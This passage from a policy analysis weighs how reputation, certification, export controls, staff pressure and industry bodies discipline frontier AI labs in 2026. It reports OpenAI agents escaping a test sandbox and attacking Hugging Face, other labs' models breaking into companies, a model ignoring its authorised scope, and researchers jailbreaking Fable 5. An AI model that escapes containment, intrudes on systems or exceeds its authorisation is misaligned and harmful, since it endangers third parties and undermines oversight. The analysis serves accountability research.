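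The timing makes Anthropic look like Lab B, the hypothetical lab that let its certificate lapse. It rewrote the promise before its models reached the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep, so there was no breach to punish. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. A lab with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot rewrite the standard. It would have to leave the scheme or narrow the certificate's scope, and a customer could at least ask the certifier about either.

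Investors did not seem to mind, and in May they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives that run rate for the end of July, based on one unnamed source. The US Department of Defense did penalise Anthropic in the first half of the year by calling it a "supply-chain risk", but it did so because Anthropic kept a restriction that barred the Pentagon from using its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

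### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is closer to a serious audit finding than to a lapse. During a test of their hacking skills, its agents escaped a closed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, promises safeguards in proportion to a model's dangers. It is debatable whether the attack broke that promise, and there was no certifier to decide.

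Freedman and Hadfield, who have long promoted outside verification, write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That claim is too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The claim fits Anthropic better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had detected at the time.

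OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of September, reports that OpenAI's agents had also entered government websites in Australia and the United States and leaked users' images onto other companies' sites.

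The strongest official reaction came from Australia, where an agent had gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it announced plans for binding rules, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises. Frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". There is no draft law or start date yet. The rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, so OpenAI's failure would lead to new obligations for its rivals too.

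Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that the White House wanted the industry to police itself. One official told her that if the companies were so worried, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

Customers reacted less visibly. No large buyer seems to have publicly left OpenAI over the attack the way Unilever and others left IOI. OpenAI's customers had no ruling like the palm-oil association's to act on, and few had a purchasing policy that the attack plainly violated.

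### Why rising revenue does not settle the question

Press reports suggest that OpenAI's sales grew quickly after the attack. The Business Times published *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) on 13 August. Axios published *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources, on 29 September. A rise of up to 75% in under seven weeks is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

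Even if both are right, they do not show that the attack cost OpenAI nothing. Demand for AI was rising fast, and OpenAI might have grown even faster without the attack. A 2% loss of sales, about the fall in volume at IOI's specialty unit, would be $1.4 billion a year on sales of $70 billion. That would matter a great deal to the company, but outsiders could not detect it from two press reports that differ by $30 billion.

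OpenAI can't be compared with a similar lab that had no such incident, which is the usual solution, because there isn't one. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins at the end of July, and Fladgate reports that Google and Meta also confirmed containment failures. The labs also released new models at different times, so even a lab with no incident would have been a poor comparison.

A customer worried by OpenAI's agents could not easily find a supplier without similar problems. If one lab lost its certificate while its rivals kept theirs, the customer could switch to a certified rival, as in the earlier example of five labs. The lack of visible customer departures in 2026 may therefore understate what losing a certificate would cost a lab.

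A shortage of computing power may also hide the damage. A lab that can't serve everyone can replace a lost customer with one who is waiting. It would notice the loss only when supply caught up with demand.

The labs probably have better evidence. OpenAI could compare renewal rates for customers whose contracts came up just before the attack and just after it. A lower rate after the attack would be much easier to interpret than total revenue, especially if customers with strict security rules left more often than others.

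### Labs that refused to sign

Meta and xAI refused to sign all or part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright.

Neither Meta nor xAI suffered obvious harm in the following months. Meta reported 26% higher revenue for the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. In September 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced arrangements for those agencies to use Meta's Llama models and xAI's Grok. It had made similar arrangements with labs that signed the code, so these arrangements don't show that refusing helped.

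Meta's revenue is even weaker evidence of the cost than OpenAI's. Almost all of it comes from advertising, and advertisers are unlikely to move their budgets because of a code for AI developers. Meta also gave its Llama models away, so users who disapproved had no contract to cancel. For a company like this, b is small, however badly outsiders think of its safety record.

Meta and Google were not among the first signatories of the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November 2026. Six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed it. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises. Google had signed the EU code, so joining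 one scheme does not reliably predict that a lab will join the next.

Companies do not always keep the voluntary commitments they sign. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first obtained from leading labs in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

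The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The *AI Safety Index*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, has a similar problem because it relies heavily on public documents and companies' own answers. The highest grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta and xAI were in the D range.

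Neither scorecard measures whether companies with low grades lost customers or staff. The two labs at the top of the index both had to disclose break-ins by their own models in July 2026, so high grades did not predict a year without incidents. A buyer who had switched to OpenAI because of its 83% could reasonably have felt misled. An outside audit of the labs' test environments might have been more useful, because the weakness was in how the labs ran their tests and no public document would have revealed it.

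### Eighteen days without Fable 5

US export controls imposed in June 2026 are an example of a much harder penalty. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and access to it returned the next day.

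A report by Amazon researchers prompted the government to take Fable 5 off the market. The researchers had got past the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same requests on other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If that result is correct, the government removed Fable 5 for something its competitors' older models could also do.

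Anthropic changed its behavior quickly. By the end of June it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It promised to give government testers earlier access to important models and to contribute staff and computing power to joint research. It had been less cooperative before the controls. According to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted the administration's request that Anthropic withdraw Fable voluntarily.

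Such a penalty can be large. In an invented example, the earlier lab has sales of $20 billion a year and a 50% margin. If it lost a fifth of its sales for 18 days because customers would not accept an older model, it would forgo about $200 million in sales and $100 million in profit. In the last section's example, it took a whole year for losses from a withdrawn certificate to reach that level.

The 18 days were probably not Anthropic's only loss. Bove points out that the company was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will. Washington put some of the same pressure on OpenAI by asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

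A certificate could have this much force only if the government made it a condition of sale, which would make the scheme mandatory. The case is also a poor model for deterrence, because a penalty gives labs a reason to be careful only if careful labs can expect to avoid it. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and the government shut the model down anyway. Other labs may have learned to stay on good terms with the White House rather than to test their models properly.

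### Why OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge

There are better signs that reputation matters. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on labs to slow down. One of its proposals was to give outside evaluators permanent access to labs so they could verify safety measures. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

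No law required either pledge, and the White House accord on outside assessment came more than two weeks later. Fear of regulation is a more plausible motive, but Curi describes a consensus at the time that the federal government would not act soon. All US labs faced much the same risk of new federal rules, yet they responded differently. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that labs already had strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

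Reputation is a likely reason OpenAI matched the pledge. Unlike Meta, it had disclosed a series of incidents, competed directly with Anthropic for business customers, and was preparing to sell shares. If it had refused, customers and investors could have asked why. Something similar happened after Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI adopted a broadly similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

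Labs may also want rules that suit them. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that leading labs could coordinate on safety standards. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. This wouldn't explain why a lab would let evaluators into its own offices, since that is a poor way to keep competitors out.

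The pledge is a small burden on labs until evaluators arrive and find something. Labs will also have to agree on who the evaluators are. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing ones too close to the labs. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended. METR, which carried out that investigation, says it takes no funding from frontier labs. The field is small, and anyone qualified to evaluate frontier models has probably worked with people who build them.

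### Staff who leave and staff who write letters

By resigning, researchers can punish a lab in a way customers cannot, because the lab needs their skills and has trouble replacing them. In April 2026 Thomas referred to a recent spate of prominent resignations over safety. In early September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, giving up shares in a company worth about a trillion dollars. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) mentions his resignation and one other.

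Employees also put their concerns in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Supporting a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, so far more employees can do it, and a lab cannot ignore hundreds of its own engineers as easily as one who has already left.

The people who gave up that much money seem to have acted on their own view of the danger, since neither law nor fear of regulation explains their choice. Staff pressure is therefore useful evidence about reputation, although it is hard to tell how much that pressure influenced the labs. Amodei's essay appeared within days of Coxon's departure, but Amodei gave other reasons for writing it, including the Hugging Face attack and the growing role of AI in AI research.

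Resignations could weaken the pressure for safety inside a lab, since the employees who care most about it are the first to leave and those who remain may object less. Some who leave join organizations that check labs; Curi reports that one Anthropic employee left to work for METR. Withdrawing a certificate might affect staff more than customers, because employees could tell whether the certifier's complaint was true.

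### Releases that labs held back

A delayed release is better evidence of a lab's commitment to safety than a pledge, because the lab gives up money by delaying. That money is G in the earlier compliance condition, the one-off gain from an early release.

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. According to Fladgate, President Trump and the Speaker of the House responded by calling lab leaders to the White House. That meeting cannot explain the cancellation because it came afterwards, although OpenAI may have expected such a response.

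No rule obliged OpenAI to hold the model back, but ordinary law may have influenced the decision. If a customer's agent broke into a third company, the victim could sue. OpenAI also had a commercial reason that had little to do with its safety reputation, since few businesses want an agent that ignores instructions. The decision could fit the pattern of Responsible Care, whose members did best on the dangers that also threatened them.

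Meta had neither signed the EU code nor joined the call for a coordinated slowdown, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it too held back a model. Outside commitments may therefore not be what causes labs to delay releases.

Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, although it could have sold the model widely. Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave everyone else Fable 5, whose filters it had deliberately set to refuse many harmless requests, even though it expected this to frustrate users. These decisions are harder to explain by concern for its own customers, because the likely victims of Mythos 5's misuse were strangers.

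All this happened less than four months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the company was still willing to make sacrifices for safety without the promise. But fear of the government may have contributed. Anthropic had been working closely with federal agencies for weeks before launch, while the agencies prepared an executive order on AI security that appeared on 2 June.

### Why Britain did not get to test Mythos 5.1

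Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release if their developers agree. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported that no lab had previously withheld a major model from the institute in this way, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable US organisations got access, and Anthropic gave no public reason at the time.

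A likely explanation, which Politico later reported, is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic's own explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 was in a similar position in late June, when the government approved access for selected American organisations and Anthropic was still negotiating to include foreign partners.

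Unlike the export controls in June, this was a request, and it does not explain everything. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in about the same week. The request concerned who tested first, so the two cases are consistent if American testers had already finished with Astra, but the reports do not say whether they had. The reports also do not date the request, so Anthropic may have decided before receiving it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted a second model that Anthropic had declined to submit within a month, which makes an oversight unlikely.

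The White House request probably explains most of it. Anthropic had no general objection to European testers, since the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September. But Anthropic had lost its best selling point for 18 days that summer because it had fallen out of favor with the same government. After that, refusing a request from Washington would have been risky.

The decision had few consequences for Anthropic in Britain. The government did not criticise the company and stressed that AISI still worked closely with it. This restraint is understandable because AISI needs access to the next model, and evaluators in California have admitted to similar caution. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on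 AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth".

The ISO clauses require a certifier to suspend a company that does not allow the required audits. If a British certifier's audit had included testing each new model, the certifier would have had to suspend Anthropic in this episode for doing what the American government asked. Customers might reasonably have ignored that suspension and taken the next one less seriously.

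### A standards body that is still a plan

The labs may soon have an industry body whose approval they could lose. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, and The Straits Times reports they were looking at a model similar to FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan who hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The three labs do not appear to have formed the body yet.

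A Chinese summary of that article, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the founders plan to call the organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The organization would approve auditors, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself.

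The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly objected. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. So the labs are responding to an invitation as much as to a threat, and they may hope to write the rules before Congress does.

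An industry-run club tends to choose the standard that suits its members, as van 't Veld and Kotchen's model predicts. A person who had worked with an earlier industry group doubted that a new body would solve much. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first evaluations, so they would have no approval to lose.
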